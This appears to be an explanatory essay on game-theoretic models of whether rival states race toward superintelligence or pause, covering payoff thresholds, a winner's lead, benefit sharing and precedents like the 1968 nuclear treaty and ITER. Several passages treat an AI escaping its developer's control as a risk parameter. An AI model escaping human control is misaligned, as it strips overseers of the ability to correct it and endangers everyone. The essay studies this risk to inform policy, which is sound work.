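Countries might hold back from racing, even if they disagree on aims and dislike each other, if racing is likely to leave them worse off. *Against racing to AGI* begins with the usual case for racing, in which each country gets a payoff of 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race, while a country that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Each country then does better by racing, whatever the other does. The paper argues that these payoffs make racing look better than it is, because a rushed AI might escape the winner's control, spies could steal the leader's model, and a frightened rival might attack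 its data centres. In the paper's final version, each country gets 5 if both hold back and 1 if both race, and a country that races alone gets only 3. A country should then hold back if it thinks the chance that the other will do so is more than one in three. That threshold is only illustrative, because the payoffs are meant only to rank the outcomes.

Roussel and colleagues worked out the conditions more exactly in May 2026. In their model, two states each choose to race or to pause. Racing makes a state faster, but a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI. Pausing means taking every precaution, which removes that danger. The pause is temporary, so one of the two still builds superintelligence eventually.

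A safe victory is worth 1 and a safe defeat is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so the loser gets nothing if W is 1. If either state loses control, both lose C.

Suppose the states are equally capable, W is 1 and C is 2. If both pause, each has an even chance of a safe victory, worth 0.50. If one races while the other pauses, its chance of winning rises to about 82% (at the lower of the paper's two settings for technological uncertainty), and its average payoff is

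0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15 × 2) = 0.45.

A state does better to pause if it expects the other to pause. But if it expects the other to race, pausing is worth −0.06 and racing is worth 0.13, so it does better to race. Roussel and colleagues call this situation Trust, because either both states pausing or both racing can last, and each state's choice depends on what it expects of the other.

Their formulas imply that, when two states are equally capable, a state should pause if its rival pauses and C is at least 2.59W − 1. If C is at least 9.86W − 1, it should pause even if its rival races.

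| Winner's advantage (W) | Cost of losing control at which both can pause | Cost at which each pauses whatever the other does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 3.9 |
| 0.3 | Any | 2.0 |

Both states race at values below those in the middle column, and both pause without needing any assurance at values above those in the right-hand column. Greater uncertainty about whether superintelligence is achievable also helps, because a sprint is then less likely to decide who wins. At the paper's higher setting for uncertainty, the 1.6 in the top row falls to about 0.8.

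A lead can make mutual restraint harder. Suppose C is still 2 and W is still 1, but one state is ahead by 0.1 and racing adds 0.15 to a state's speed. If the leader pauses, the state behind gets 0.27 by pausing and 0.34 by racing, so it races, and the leader then races too. Mahmood (2026), in *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, argues that past arms control succeeded only between equals, and that Washington now wants a two-year lead before talking to Beijing. If the model is right, that lead could make Beijing less willing to pause.

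The model depends heavily on what leaders believe. Roussel and colleagues point to opinion polls, expert warnings and new government safety institutes as signs that people are taking loss of control more seriously. But Trump said in September that critics were "bringing up things that won't happen". If a government thought racing added only a 2% risk, and gained correspondingly less speed from it, the threshold would rise from 1.6 to 3.5. The model also assumes that a pause makes superintelligence completely safe, which nobody knows how to do, and that each state can tell whether the other has paused.

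Some strategists would rely on threats instead. Under a scheme called mutual assured AI malfunction, states would sabotage any project that came close to superintelligence, so nobody would try to build it. This requires no shared purpose or treaty. But *Against racing to AGI* warns that if data centres became too secure for cyberattacks, missiles would be the only threat left.

### Sharing benefits between countries

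In the moratorium model, sharing can help by making defeat less bad. Suppose two states are equally capable, C is 1, and the loser gets nothing. If one state pauses, the other gets 0.57 from racing and 0.50 from pausing, so both race. If the winner had to give the loser a fifth of its gains, racing would be worth 0.47 and pausing would still be worth 0.50. A share far smaller than an equal split would therefore be enough for both to pause.

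This works only if the loser wants what the winner can share. A yearly payment would do little to reassure a country that fears military domination, especially if the payer could stop it at any time. The same goes for access to AI services. Anthropic's customers lost access to its models in June 2026 because of one government's decision, and a foreign government could lose access to an American superintelligence just as suddenly. Handing over the model itself would be harder to reverse, but it would give the recipient a better starting point for its own race.

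Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most countries agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections, partly in return for help with peaceful nuclear power. Most have kept to the agreement. But India, which never signed, made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

A joint international project would go further, because no member would win alone. It could also replace several competing teams with one and let each country's scientists see what the others were doing. The United States, China and Russia are all members of the ITER fusion reactor project in France, and all members share the results. ITER is more than a decade behind its original schedule, but slower development might be an advantage for superintelligence.

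But nobody expects to dominate the world with ITER. Members of a superintelligence project would fight over who gave the system its instructions, and any of them could take what its scientists had learned and start a secret project at home. A project limited to the United States and its allies would reduce competition among them but could frighten China into moving faster.

The closest precedent is discouraging. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority to control all dangerous nuclear work, and offered to give up its own bombs once the controls were in place. The Soviet Union refused, partly because the United States would have kept its monopoly in the meantime. A country with a lead in AI would similarly have to decide when to give up that lead, and its rivals would want it to do so before they stopped their own work.
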